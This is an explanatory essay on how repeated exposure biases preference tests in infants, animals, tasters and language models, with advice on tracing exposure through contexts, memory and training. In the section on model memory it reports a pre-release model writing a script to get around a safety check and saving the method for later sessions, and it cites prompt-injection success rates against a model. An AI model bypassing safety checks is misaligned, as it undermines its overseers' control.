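# Repeated exposure as a confound in preference tests of AI models

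## Preference tests, habituation and language models: the background

A preference test offers a subject two options and treats the difference in its responses as evidence of what it likes. Psychologists run such tests on animals and infants, food researchers run them on tasters, and AI researchers now run them on language models. Suppose an infant sees picture A five times, then sees A next to a new picture, B, and looks longer at B. The infant may like B better, but an infant who liked both pictures equally and had seen enough of A would also look longer at B, and so might one who liked A better at first sight. If nothing about the room or the side of the screen favoured B, the result shows that the infant can tell the pictures apart, but not which one it likes.

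The same doubt arises in principle when researchers show a language model one item several times and then have it choose between that item and a new one. Whether it arises in practice depends on how repetition affects the model, and models differ from infants in relevant ways.

### Paired comparison, preference and discrimination

In a paired comparison, a subject responds to two options and the experimenter interprets a difference in response as a preference or a discrimination. The experimenter often presents both options at once, as when a taster points to one of two cups, but can also present them one after the other and compare the responses. The infant with the pictures took a third form of the test, common in infant research, in which the experimenter familiarises the subject with one option before testing with both. This form deliberately gives the subject more exposure to one option.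 The other two forms can create unequal exposure by accident, when one option appears in many trials of the same session.

Discrimination is a weaker claim than preference, since a subject can respond differently to two stimuli without liking either one better. *Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaflets when touched. *Learning in Plants* (Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, 2016) recounts an early experiment in which a leaflet stopped closing after repeated drops of water but closed again when touched by a finger. The paper takes this as evidence that the plant can discriminate between the two stimuli. A finger may simply press harder than a drop, but distinguishing degrees of force would still be discrimination. No one would conclude that the plant prefers fingers, but people make that kind of inference much more easily about infants and language models, because they readily credit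 both with likes. To support a claim of preference, the subject has to make the same choice when it has had the same history with both options.

### Habituation

The leaflet's fading response to water is an example of habituation, a decline in response to a repeated stimulus that does not involve sensory adaptation (a loss of sensitivity in the sense organ) or fatigue of the senses or muscles. This definition comes from *Habituation Revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2008), and the review *Habituation to pain* quotes it. Thompson and Spencer drew up the first list of habituation's characteristics in 1966. It had nine, which Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* summarizes. *Habituation Revisited* revised the list and expanded it to ten.

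An experimenter cannot make that exclusion from a falling curve alone. *The mechanism of dishabituation* (2014) reports an experiment that makes it possible. Twenty-four students wore electrodes on two fingers to record the brief rise in skin conductance that follows a noticeable sound. They heard ten identical tones, 13 to 15 seconds apart, then one tone of a different pitch, then the old tone again. The response shrank and levelled off over the ten tones, then grew for the new tone. When the old tone returned, the response was larger than it had been just before the new tone. Some students heard a 1,000-hertz tone repeatedly and a 1,500-hertz tone as the new one, while others heard the reverse, so pitch alone cannot explain the pattern.

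The stronger response to the new tone illustrates stimulus specificity, which means that the response declines mainly for the repeated stimulus. If the students' skin response had just worn out, the new tone would have drawn a weak response too. However, habituation to one stimulus also spreads to similar ones.

The recovery of the response to the old tone is called dishabituation. (Infant researchers also use the word for renewed interest in the new stimulus itself.) This recovery is also evidence against fatigue, because one more stimulus should tire a subject further. In this experiment the evidence is slightly weaker, though, because the new tone took up one place in the sequence. The old tone therefore had about twice its usual rest before it came back, and the extra rest may explain part of the larger response.

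The remaining feature is recovery after rest, or spontaneous recovery. On its own, it rules out few other explanations for a declining response, since a tired muscle also recovers. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier therefore advise experimenters to leave gaps long enough for sensory adaptation to wear off and check whether the decline persists. Hall and Rodríguez note in *Habituation and Conditioning* (2017) that it sometimes does, with responsiveness falling from session to session as well as within one.

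Similar checks help separate habituation from satiation in animals that work for food or water. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, recommend tests of specificity and dishabituation for this purpose. They also found that animals respond less as a session goes on when the only reward is a light coming on, which satiation can't explain.

Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026) put the characteristics into mathematical form in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*. If y[k] is the peak response to presentation k, habituation requires that y[k+1] is never larger than y[k] and is strictly smaller over an initial run of presentations. Recovery requires that, after some number of skipped presentations, the response exceeds its last value before the gap. Smart and colleagues treat only these two conditions as necessary. A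 muscle that tires and recovers would meet both, so an experimenter who wants to rule out fatigue also needs to show specificity or dishabituation, which their scheme leaves optional.

They also construct a minimal system that meets both conditions. It has a memory that fills with each presentation and leaks in between, and the response shrinks as the memory fills. In a simplified version with discrete steps, each presentation adds 1 to the memory, half of the memory drains before the next step, and the response equals 1 / (1 + memory), with the memory measured just before the presentation. Five presentations of A then produce responses of 1.00, 0.67, 0.57, 0.53 and 0.52, and a sixth would produce 0.51. B has a separate memory that is still empty, so its first presentation produces 1.00. This is about twice the response to A, although nothing in the system represents liking. If the next five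 presentations of A are skipped, the response to A recovers to 0.97.

Habituation does not require a brain. Smart and colleagues describe it in a single-celled pond organism, *Stentor coeruleus*, and in an electronic circuit where a capacitor serves as the leaky memory. The lack of a nervous system is therefore no reason to assume that software cannot habituate. It is more useful to ask whether a language model has anything that functions as this memory.

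### What a language model carries from one trial to the next

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Training sets the weights, the numbers used in this computation, and they ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. Unlike an infant's brain, which changes slightly with each trial, a model's weights are therefore the same after a thousand trials as before the first.

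Even when a model's weights are fixed, the text it processes can change from trial to trial. Each model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, and anything in that window can affect the next token, including the instructions, earlier questions and the model's own earlier answers. A researcher can run forty trials in two ways. The first is to give each trial a fresh context, meaning a call to the model that contains no earlier trial. With fixed weights and fresh contexts, an item that appeared in an earlier trial is as new to the model as one that did not. The second is to run all forty trials as a single conversation, so that the last question follows 39 earlier questions and their answers.

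Even within a single conversation, the parallel with the leaky memory is loose. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to retrieve relevant material from anywhere in the context. Smart and colleagues point out that a transformer is not a fading-memory system, because it is designed so that its dependence on earlier text does not decay with distance. Their account therefore gives no particular reason to expect that repetition will weaken a model's response or that unrelated text will restore it, though it rules out neither effect. A model trained on human writing has processed many passages in which people grow tired of hearing the same thing, and it might reproduce that pattern without any mechanism like the one in *Stentor*. Some newer designs also combine attention with layers that do have a fading memory.

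Chance is a further complication. The software usually draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Suppose the only possible tokens are "A" and "B", with raw scores of 2 and 1. The model then answers "A" about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and almost 100% near zero. So a researcher who sends the identical prompt five times, each in a fresh context, may well get "A" four times and then "B". That sequence might suggest boredom in an infant, but here it is due to chance, and only the share of each answer over many calls is informative.

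In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models at temperature 1.0. In one forced-choice experiment, each prompt contained two questions, labelled A and B, and an instruction to pick the one the model would prefer to answer. The model had to begin its reply with the letter of its choice and then answer that question. Wang and colleagues required the answer so that the choice would have a consequence, which is why they call the results revealed rather than stated preferences.

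A prompt of this kind resembles a side-by-side test, except that one option always comes before the other. Many models show a position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the prompt, so Wang and colleagues randomised which question came first.

### From choices to scores

A few hundred forced choices yield a long record of wins and losses. To turn it into one score per option, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on playing strength and to its later formalisation by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each option has a positive strength, and the probability that option i beats option j is

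P(i beats j) = strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j).

If a question about how magnets work has strength 3 and a request for a restaurant tip has strength 1, the model predicts that the magnet question will be chosen over the request 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, of the time. Doubling every strength would leave the predictions unchanged, so a strength has meaning only relative to the others. Wang and colleagues report strengths on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of about 191 points corresponds to a 75% chance of being chosen. They typically found a gap of over 600 points between the most and least favoured types of question, which corresponds to a 97% chance that the most favoured type is chosen.

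For ten options, the Bradley–Terry model describes all 45 pairwise probabilities with nine free parameters. It can do this only by assuming that the options fall into one consistent order, and Fang and colleagues note that it fails where preferences run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a further assumption, that judgments are independent across pairs, and notes that real data often violate the model's assumptions. Independence matters most for repeated exposure. If an option draws a weaker response at its fifth appearance than at its first, it has no single strength. The fitting procedure will still assign it one, and that score will reflect both the option's appeal and its earlier appearances in the test.

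### Three uses of preference tests in AI

Wang and colleagues study a model's own choices. They found, for instance, that models favour requests to explain a concept and avoid requests for product recommendations or ethical judgments. Researchers want such results because a model might work less hard on tasks it tends to avoid, its preferences might clash with those of its users, and some philosophers think preferences bear on whether AI systems have a welfare to protect. In each case researchers want to measure the preference itself, and an exposure effect (any change that earlier presentations of an item cause in the response to it) would be mistaken for the model's own preference.

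Developers also use a model as a judge. They give it a prompt and two answers, usually from two other models, and ask which answer is better. The judge stands in for a human rater at far lower cost, and developers are not studying its own preferences. Fang and colleagues describe how a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the competing models from comparisons of their answers. If repetition swayed the judge, the error would affect the results for the models being compared.

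Finally, people compare the outputs of models. Their choices can also be used to rank models and to train them. Developers fit a reward model to predict human choices, then train a language model to score well on it. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) describes a small test in which raters saw a reference layout with two attempts to reproduce it and chose the closer one. Each reference had five attempts, which the researchers paired in all ten possible ways. A rater who judges all ten pairs sees each attempt four times and the reference ten times, and researchers can't give a human a fresh context for each pair as they can a model.

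## How repetition produces a false preference in animals, infants and tasters

Simple arithmetic shows how large a false preference habituation can produce, and that the error can favour either option.

### A worked example

Suppose an infant finds pictures A and B equally attractive and would look at each for 10 seconds the first time it appeared. Suppose also that each exposure to a picture cuts the time the infant looks at it by 20%. After one exposure to A, the infant looks at it for 8 seconds, after two for 6.4 seconds, and after five for 10 × 0.8⁵, or 3.3 seconds. B is still new, so the infant would look at it for 10 seconds. If the infant then sees the pictures side by side and divides its attention in the same proportion, B gets 10 / (10 + 3.3), or 75%, of it.

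An error of this size can hide a strong preference. If the infant found A twice as attractive as B at first sight, A would draw only 6.6 seconds of attention after five exposures, and B would get 60% of the total. A would have to be about three times as attractive as B at first sight for the two to draw equal attention.

The bias shrinks when habituation to A spreads to B, as it does between similar stimuli. If each exposure to A also multiplies the response to B by 0.9, the infant looks at B for only 5.9 seconds when it first appears, and B's share of looking time falls to 64%. If the habituation spreads completely, the infant looks at each picture for 3.3 seconds and seems to have no preference.

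The same habituation can also make A score higher. Suppose the experimenter shows each picture once, always with A first, and B is so similar to A that the fall in response carries over fully. A scores 10 and B scores 8. The infant, its rate of habituation and the order of the pictures are the same as in the first procedure, but the experimenter now records the response the first time A appears instead of starting after five exposures.

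### When the result shows discrimination

In the first procedure, an infant who could not tell the pictures apart would have treated B as another showing of A and looked equally at both. An infant who looked longer at B must therefore have remembered something of A and noticed a difference. Researchers developed the method to test for this ability, and *Novelty, familiarity, and infant reasoning* (Slater, 2004) describes it as the customary way to study whether infants can discriminate between stimuli that they initially look at equally.

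The inference holds only if nothing else favoured B, so experimenters usually familiarise half the infants with A and half with B. If both groups look longer at the new picture, the infants can tell the pictures apart, but the result doesn't show that either picture is more attractive.

The second procedure supports neither conclusion. An infant who saw A twice would also have scored 10 and then 8, so the scores could come from an infant who noticed no difference or one who was getting tired. To show discrimination in a sequence like this, the experimenter needs a comparison group that sees A both times. If infants who see B second look at it more than the comparison group looks at the repeated A, they have told A and B apart.

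An infant who looks equally long at two pictures may still be able to tell them apart. The infant may find both equally interesting, or a real liking for A may offset the novelty of B.

### Looking time and exposure in the RANCH experiments

*A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults* measures in unusually fine detail how looking changes with exposure. Researchers at MIT and Stanford tested 103 infants aged 7 to 10 months over video calls. Each infant watched six blocks, which began with a run of identical exposures. In each exposure, a curtain opened, an animated animal walked, crawled or swam in place for three seconds, and the curtain closed. A single test trial then showed either the same animal or a new one. Software measured how long the infant watched before looking away for two seconds, up to one minute.

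The number of exposures before the test ranged from 0 to 9. The researchers divided the infants into three groups and tested each infant after three different amounts of exposure, once with the old animal and once with a new one for each amount. They also randomised which animal in a pair was repeated, so that an especially appealing animal could not produce the result by itself.

The more often infants had seen the repeated animal, the less they looked at it. After eight exposures they looked about 2.3 times as long at a new animal as at the old one, and after nine exposures about 1.7 times as long. (These ratios are converted from the paper's coefficients, which are on a logarithmic scale.) The two figures come from different groups of about 30 infants each, so the drop doesn't show that the effect was fading. If looking time fell by a constant proportion, each exposure multiplied it by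 0.90 to 0.94. That is a slower decline than the 0.8 in the worked example, but still enough for infants to look clearly longer at the new animal.

The infants did not look longer at the familiar animal at any level of exposure, and neither did 470 adults who took a similar test online. The adults pressed a key to move through sequences of animals at their own pace. Each sequence repeated one animal up to ten times, then ended with either the same animal or a new one. The adults spent less time on an animal as it repeated and more time when a new one appeared.

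Repeating an item does not always reduce the response to it. In an earlier study with different pictures, the researchers could not get replicable habituation or a replicable preference in either direction, and they switched to more appealing animals.

A second experiment measured how far habituation spreads. The researchers showed 123 infants an animal eight or nine times. The test trial then showed the same animal, the same animal facing the other way, a different animal, two copies of the animal, or a fruit or vegetable. Infants looked about 40% longer at the pair and at the fruit or vegetable than at the familiar animal. They looked about 20% longer at a different animal, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance, and hardly any longer at the reversed animal. A separate group of 35 infants with no prior exposure looked about equally at single animals, pairs and vegetables,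 which suggests that the first group's longer looking at vegetables was not simply a liking for vegetables.

### Looking as a search for information

RANCH stands for Rational Action, Noisy Choice for Habituation. The model treats looking as a way of gathering information. Each moment of looking gives the learner one noisy sample of the stimulus, and the learner uses these samples to refine its estimate of what kind of thing it is seeing. Before taking another sample, it works out the expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the next sample would shift its beliefs:

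expected information gain = average of KL(beliefs after the next sample, current beliefs).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The learner compares this gain with a fixed value representing what it could learn by looking elsewhere. The higher the gain, the more likely the learner is to keep looking.

A much simpler case, in which the learner estimates a single number, shows why looking declines. The learner's initial uncertainty about the number equals the noise in one sample (both measured as variances). After n samples, the expected information gain from the next one is ½ ln((n + 2) / (n + 1)). This is 0.35 for the first sample, 0.08 for the sixth and 0.02 for the twenty-sixth. In simulations of the infant experiment, RANCH took five samples per exposure, so the twenty-sixth sample is the first one after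 five exposures, when the learner can expect to gain almost nothing from another look. The full model also estimates how much the members of a category vary, so a new animal that fits the category badly makes looking worthwhile again.

Liking plays no part in the RANCH model. It predicts longer looks at a new animal because the infant can expect to learn from it, and it would predict the same for an animal the infant found unpleasant. If RANCH is even roughly right about infants, a long look is a poor measure of liking even before any stimulus has been repeated.

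The evidence for the model is good within its domain. It fitted the data poorly when the researchers removed either the noise or the learning. With the settings that best fitted the first experiment, it also predicted the second reasonably well, accounting for about two-thirds of the variation in infants' average looking times. However, infants responded more strongly to a change in number than to a change of animal, while the model predicted the opposite. The researchers suggest that infants have some concept of number that a model built on visual similarity lacks.

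### Familiarity first, novelty later

An older and far more influential account, proposed by Hunter and Ames in 1988, predicts by contrast that infants who have only begun to take in a stimulus prefer to keep looking at it, and turn to something new once they have little left to learn. *ManyBabies 5*, from an international collaboration of infant laboratories, lists three factors that determine when the switch comes. More familiarisation brings an infant closer to it, older infants reach it sooner, and a more difficult task delays it. This means the direction of the error in a preference test depends on the amount of exposure. After brief exposure the infant looks longer at the repeated picture, after long exposure it looks longer at the new one, and somewhere in between it looks equally at both.

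RANCH predicts no early preference for the familiar, because a learner that maximises information about a single concept always gains more from the new stimulus. The experimental results are consistent with RANCH, but they do not refute Hunter and Ames, who would expect an early switch under these conditions because the animals shown were simple and the infants were at least seven months old. Even a single exposure showed the moving animal for three seconds, and a brief familiarity phase could have ended by then. The researchers acknowledge that a small familiarity preference might need a larger sample to detect. They also cite language research in which infants who hear words from their native language in running speech prefer the familiar ones throughout the first year.

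The main objection to Hunter and Ames's model is that it makes this defence too easy. The model does not specify how fast an infant takes in a stimulus or how to measure what remains to be learned, so it can explain any result afterwards without having predicted it. If infants look longer at the old picture, a researcher can say that they had not finished learning it. If they look longer at the new one, the researcher can say that they had finished, and if they look equally at both, that they were tested just as their preference was switching.

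*What's in a looking time preference?* notes that studies of the same infant ability often report opposite directions of preference. In *Making Sense of Infant Familiarity and Novelty Responses to Words*, DePaolis, Keren-Portnoy and Vihman (2016) tested 59 ten-month-olds on familiar and unfamiliar words and found mixed preferences. They argue that a preference in either direction can sometimes serve as the same sign of progress in language. They may be right, but testing this requires a measure other than looking time to predict which infants will prefer familiar words and which will prefer unfamiliar ones. Otherwise almost any departure from equal looking would support the claim.

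RANCH faced a milder version of the same objection. A peer reviewer asked whether the model had too many adjustable parts and what result would falsify it. The researchers replied that the network used to represent each image was pretrained and added no free parameters, and that the model would be falsified by larger errors that persisted across several studies or sets of stimuli. That criterion is fairly loose. Still, unlike Hunter and Ames's model, which is too imprecise for such a test, RANCH produced numerical predictions for a new experiment with its four free parameters already set, although the researchers had to rescale the image data more heavily for that experiment.

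Houston-Price and Nakai (2004), in *Distinguishing novelty and familiarity effects in infant preference procedures*, considered the problem of interpreting results from preference procedures. Cohen (2004), in *Uses and misuses of habituation and related preference paradigms*, replied that the problem is real and arises when infants are only partly familiar with a stimulus, because no one can then predict whether they will prefer it or a new one. Cohen added that the problem has a simple solution in most cases, but that some popular procedures make it worse.

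As a safeguard, experimenters commonly repeat the stimulus until each infant has habituated, instead of giving every infant the same number of exposures. A typical rule is to stop when average looking time over the last three trials falls below half the average over the first three. An infant whose looking time drops to 80% of its previous level with each exposure meets this rule on the seventh trial, while one whose looking time drops to 90% meets it on the tenth. If the experimenter stopped after five trials for everyone, the two infants would enter the test at different stages of habituation. The rule makes a novelty preference more predictable, which helps the experimenter detect whether infants can tell the stimuli apart. But that preference still isn't evidence of liking, because the procedure deliberately maximises the difference in exposure.

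The ManyBabies 5 project should provide the first large test of Hunter and Ames's predictions. The team planned to recruit at least 1,280 infants aged 3 to 15 months, in about 40 laboratories. In each of 12 trials, the infant sees an unfamiliar figure or fractal pattern, simple or complex, and then sees it beside a new one. The amount of familiarisation varies between trials. Most laboratories were to measure it by how long the infant actually looked, which equalises exposure better than showing the image for a fixed time. The team originally planned to submit its results by the end of 2024, but Lancaster University's *ManyBabies 5* project page dates the university's own part in the study from May 2025 to August 2026. As of early December 2026, the team does not appear to have published any results.

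### Rats that work for a light

Animal experiments often measure preference by effort, on the assumption that an animal works harder for what it values more. Repetition can distort this measure too. In the light-reward experiments of Lloyd and colleagues, a lamp lights up for five seconds when a rat pokes its snout into a hole.

In one experiment, some rats got the light for every poke, while others got it only about once every six minutes however often they poked. The second group poked more. Hungry or thirsty animals usually do the reverse, responding more when food or water comes more often. Lloyd and colleagues attribute the difference to habituation, which they think weakens the appeal of a light much faster than that of food. An experimenter who measured value by the rate of poking would conclude that the light was worth more to the second group. However, the two schedules also differ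 in how much unrewarded poking they require, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exposure.

An experiment by Lloyd and colleagues looks even more like a preference test. They trained rats to poke to turn on a lamp at the front of the chamber. In a one-hour test, poking fell steadily during the first half hour. The experimenters then switched the reward to a lamp at the rear, and poking rose above its level at the same point in earlier sessions. Someone who saw only the totals for the two lamps might well mistake this effect for a preference for the rear lamp.

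The rise is a case of stimulus specificity, and a companion experiment produced dishabituation. The front lamp remained the reward throughout, but halfway through the hour a loud warbling tone sounded for six minutes, and the rats poked more for the lamp while the tone lasted. Lloyd and colleagues cited both experiments as work in preparation, so fewer details are available than for the comparison of schedules.

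People behave similarly when the rewards are small. Lloyd and colleagues describe a study in which participants clicked on a square to earn food, pictures or statements such as "good job". Once a participant's clicking had dropped to less than a third of its initial rate, the experimenters changed something, such as the type of reward or just the screen colour. Of the participants who got a change, 89% started clicking faster. A test that measured value by clicking would have recorded an increase, even though a new screen colour does not make praise any more valuable.

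### First and last in tasting

The order of samples affects which one tasters say they prefer, even though tasters, unlike infants and rats, can report what they like. Hunt (1993), in *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater*, analysed the largest single test covered here. In ten American shopping malls, 8,000 people chewed one gum for 12 minutes, drank a glass of water, waited, and chewed a second gum for 12 minutes. When the gums were unwrapped and anonymous, 63.4% of people preferred the one they had chewed first. When the brand was visible, 58.2% did. Each gum came first equally often, so both figures would have been close to 50% if order had no effect.

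The bias was weaker when people judged a specific property. Only about 54% named the first gum as sweeter or softer. Hunt had expected this, on the theory that order matters most when the judgment is hard, and deciding which gum is better overall means weighing many properties at once.

Similarity also makes the judgment harder. Hunt describes a 1956 experiment in which Mitchell gave people pairs of whiskeys that ranged from very different to identical. People favored the first glass more as the whiskeys became more alike, and most when both glasses held the same whiskey. This is the sign reversal from the worked example, in which A scores 10 and a similar B scores 8.

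In *Making Choices While Smelling, Tasting, and Listening*, Biswas, Labrecque and colleagues (2014) found that a large enough difference between two options reverses the order effect. In their first experiment, 44 restaurant customers each tasted two flavoured waters. Some got a stronger and a weaker lemonade, and 76% preferred the one they tasted first. The others got a lemonade and a strawberry-watermelon drink, and 70% preferred the one they tasted last. A separate group had rated the three drinks about equally good, and the experimenters randomised the order. Biswas and colleagues found the same pattern with chocolates, scented paper strips and music.

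| Products in the test | Participants | Similar products: chose the first | Different products: chose the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flavoured waters | 44 | 76% | 70% |
| Chocolates | 51 | 69% | 68% |
| Scented strips | 163 | 72% | 65–67% |
| Flavoured waters with brand information | 175 | 64% | 67% |
| Three music clips | 73 | 61% | 63% |
| Two music clips, "no preference" allowed | 118 | 63% | 63% |

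Biswas and colleagues explain the pattern by two opposing effects. Habituation to the first product carries over to the second and makes it less enjoyable, especially when the two are alike. But the memory of the first product fades while the taster samples the second, which favours the second. When the products differ, less habituation carries over and the fading memory has the larger effect.

To test this explanation, they had 108 students smell a scented strip, then a cup, then a second strip. When the cup held unscented cotton balls, 71% of those who smelled two similar scents chose the first. When it held coffee beans, which perfume shops offer customers to refresh the nose, only 33% did. The delay was the same in both cases, so time alone does not explain the difference. The coffee appears to have interrupted the habituation, leaving only the advantage of being smelled last.

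The groups in these experiments were small. The 76% in the first experiment was 16 of 21 people, and several of the results for the last product miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, as does the shift to the last of two similar scents after coffee. The consistency across products is stronger evidence than any single result. Guessing by people who noticed no difference is also unlikely to explain the first product's advantage. When participants could report no preference between two similar music clips, only 15% did, while 63% preferred the first clip and 22% the second.

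It is less certain that habituation is the right explanation. Mitchell found that the first whiskey lost its advantage if people drank another whiskey before the test. Hunt objects that the second test whiskey should still suffer more, since it now follows two drinks instead of one. Whether it does depends on how the response declines. If every drink multiplies the response by 0.8, a warm-up changes the scores from 10 and 8 to 8 and 6.4, and the first whiskey keeps the same proportional lead. If the response drops steeply and then levels off, as in the leaky-memory system of the previous section, the warm-up changes the scores from 1.00 and 0.67 to 0.67 and 0.57, and most of the lead disappears. Mitchell's result therefore fits the second kind of habituation. But it is hard to see how a dulled palate could explain another study Hunt cites, in which women wore out one pair of stockings and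 then a second, and rated the first pair higher on most points.

The first product does not always win among similar goods. Hunt reports a review of 247 paired comparisons of foods in which the second product led by at least two percentage points in 115 tests and the first in only 60. The review did not give sample sizes, and chance could easily produce a two-point lead in a small test, but chance alone would not favour the second product almost twice as often as the first. A tester who knows only that two foods are on the market and which one came first cannot safely predict which one the order will favour.

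### When repetition raises liking

In people, repetition can also increase the response to an item, rather than reduce it as in the examples so far. The psychologist Robert Zajonc named this the mere exposure effect in 1968, in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*. He showed people nonsense words, invented Chinese-like characters and photographs of strangers, varying how often each item appeared from zero to 25 times. People rated the items they had seen more often more favourably, even though they had learned nothing good about them.

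A later experiment by Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc, published in 1980, used paired comparisons. Participants saw irregular octagons five times each, for a thousandth of a second at a time. They then saw pairs containing one old octagon and one new one, and had to say which they had seen before and which they liked better. They picked the old one as familiar 48% of the time, no better than guessing, but as the one they liked better 60% of the time. Repetition can therefore bias a preference test even when participants cannot tell which item was repeated, so asking whether they recognise an item does not rule the effect out.

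In the worked example, a mere exposure effect replaces the multiplier of 0.8 with one above 1. If each exposure raises the response to A by 10%, five exposures raise it from 10 to 16.1, and A wins with 62% of the total although the subject liked both items equally at the start. An experimenter who expected habituation might take this as especially strong evidence that the subject likes A, because A won despite the repetition.

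The two effects can also occur in the same person at the same time, because looking and liking are different responses. Someone may glance only briefly at a familiar face, having little left to learn from it, and still rate it as more pleasant than a stranger's. The direction of the error therefore depends on what the experimenter measures and on the number of exposures. Montoya, Horton and colleagues pooled many experiments in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (2017) and found that liking tends to rise over the first exposures and then fall with further ones. Hunter and Ames drew a similar curve for infants' looking. In both cases, an experimenter who does not know where a subject is on the curve cannot tell which option the repetition has favoured.

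## Finding where a model meets the same item more than once

An earlier presentation of an item can affect a language model's later answer only if it changed the model's weights or the text in its context window. It can also affect the test result by influencing whoever judges the answers.

Researchers can trace these routes by saving the complete text that the model received on each trial, including anything the software added, and searching it for earlier appearances of the item. They can also check that the same weights answered every trial, consider whether the model's training data may have contained the item, and find out what the person or model judging the answers had already seen.

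### Separate calls in fresh contexts

Suppose a researcher offers a model the same choice between A and B a thousand times, each time in a fresh context. Unlike the leaky-memory system described earlier, the model carries nothing over from one call to the next. The same weights process the same prompt each time, so if "A" has a probability of 73% on the first call, it has the same probability on the thousandth. The thousand answers are therefore independent draws from one distribution.

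Many providers save the intermediate results of processing a prompt and reuse them when the prompt recurs. This doesn't create repeated exposure, because the model would have computed the same numbers anyway. If the test software instead saves finished answers and returns them when a prompt recurs, a thousand answers to that prompt are all copies of a single sample.

The argument also fails if the context is not fresh or the weights are not fixed. A chat product may add saved memories or excerpts from past chats to a new prompt, and a developer may update a model without changing its name. Sometimes a different model answers. Anthropic describes an example in its September 2026 system card, a report on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model can answer instead. The security company Gray Swan tested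 Fable 5.1 with malicious instructions hidden in coding tasks, and 9.26% of the attacks succeeded. But the older Claude Opus 4.8 had produced 95% of the valid responses, and none of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Fable 5.2, where Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests about cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers those about biology. A preference test with options from both fields could therefore record the choices of three models under one name.

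Settings can also change unnoticed. Gray Swan found that the model had reasoned before answering in some runs labelled "without thinking", because Anthropic had changed a default. If a setting changes partway through a test, later answers may differ from earlier ones, and the difference may be mistaken for an effect of repetition. A researcher can check for this by sending the same prompt at intervals throughout the test, each time in a fresh context. If the answers shift by more than chance would explain, something in the system has changed.

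Repeated calls reduce the noise from random sampling, but they do not add new items. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model prefers factual questions to requests for advice, and writes several pairs to find out. On average the model chooses the factual question 60% of the time, but this probability varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With K pairs and n calls per pair, the uncertainty in the estimated average is

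standard error = √(0.2² / K + 0.2 / (K × n)).

The first term comes from the choice of pairs and the second from random sampling, where 0.2 is the average variance of a single choice. Ten pairs with ten calls each give a standard error of 7.7 points. With a thousand calls per pair, it falls only to 6.3 points. A hundred pairs with ten calls each reduce it to 2.4 points, with a tenth as many calls as ten pairs with a thousand calls each.

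### One conversation

If the researcher asks all the questions in one conversation, the prompt for each new question normally includes the earlier questions and answers. The answers are therefore not independent. If the model happened to choose A on the first trial, that choice is part of the input on the second and can affect its answer.

One reason repetition might matter is that a repeated item can receive more total attention. The attention mechanism gives each position in the history a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If A appears five times and B once, and every appearance has the same relevance score, A gets five-sixths of the total weight. *LLM Biases* (2026), a mathematical analysis of recommendation systems, calls an item's total weight its exposure and argues that unbalanced training data can further increase a frequent item's advantage. The analysis covers a single attention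 component with a simplified training goal. It also addresses only an item's influence and doesn't show whether the model will choose the item again or avoid it.

In a long conversation, the software may replace early turns with a summary to save space. Anthropic notes that this can also change how models act. The summary may reduce an item that appeared ten times to one line or omit it. The number of presentations in the model's context can therefore differ from the number the researcher planned, so the saved prompt is a better record than the plan. Starting a new conversation removes the history, unless the software keeps a separate memory.

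### Notes and memory between sessions

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with access to tools such as files and a web browser. Some agents save notes in files or a database. The software may load these notes at the start of every session, search them for material related to the current request, or let the agent open them when needed.

An exposure effect would look different depending on when the software loads a note. A note loaded at the start can influence every trial in the session. If the software retrieves notes by similarity, an old note about A may enter the context only when A appears again. The model's response to A could then change while its response to B stayed the same, which would resemble the stimulus specificity of habituation.

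Agents can also save material that the experimenter did not plan for. While monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that a near-final version had written a script to get around outages of a safety check. The model saved the method as a skill file, which holds instructions for later sessions. In a preference test, an agent could save its earlier choices in the same way.

Notes that the agent saved remain when a new session is opened, so the experimenter also has to delete them and restore any files the agent changed. The safest way is to start each trial from a clean copy of the whole environment. If the agent delegates work to other model instances, the experimenter should also save the prompts sent to them, since the agent may pass on what it has seen.

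### Exposure through training

Clearing the context does not remove what a model learned in training, and the training data may include the test items, published results or transcripts of earlier tests. To limit this overlap, Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 uses prompts, tools and detailed scenarios that differ from those in training, except where the assessment notes otherwise. Outsiders can rarely check such precautions because most developers do not publish their training data.

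Even a new test item may contain words or topics that were common in training. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for an effect of word frequency in ten open-source reward models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", and checked whether common English words scored higher.

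More frequent words usually got higher scores. But common words also tend to be more positive, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis, correcting for each word's emotional value. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more frequent words.

| Question | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
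| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

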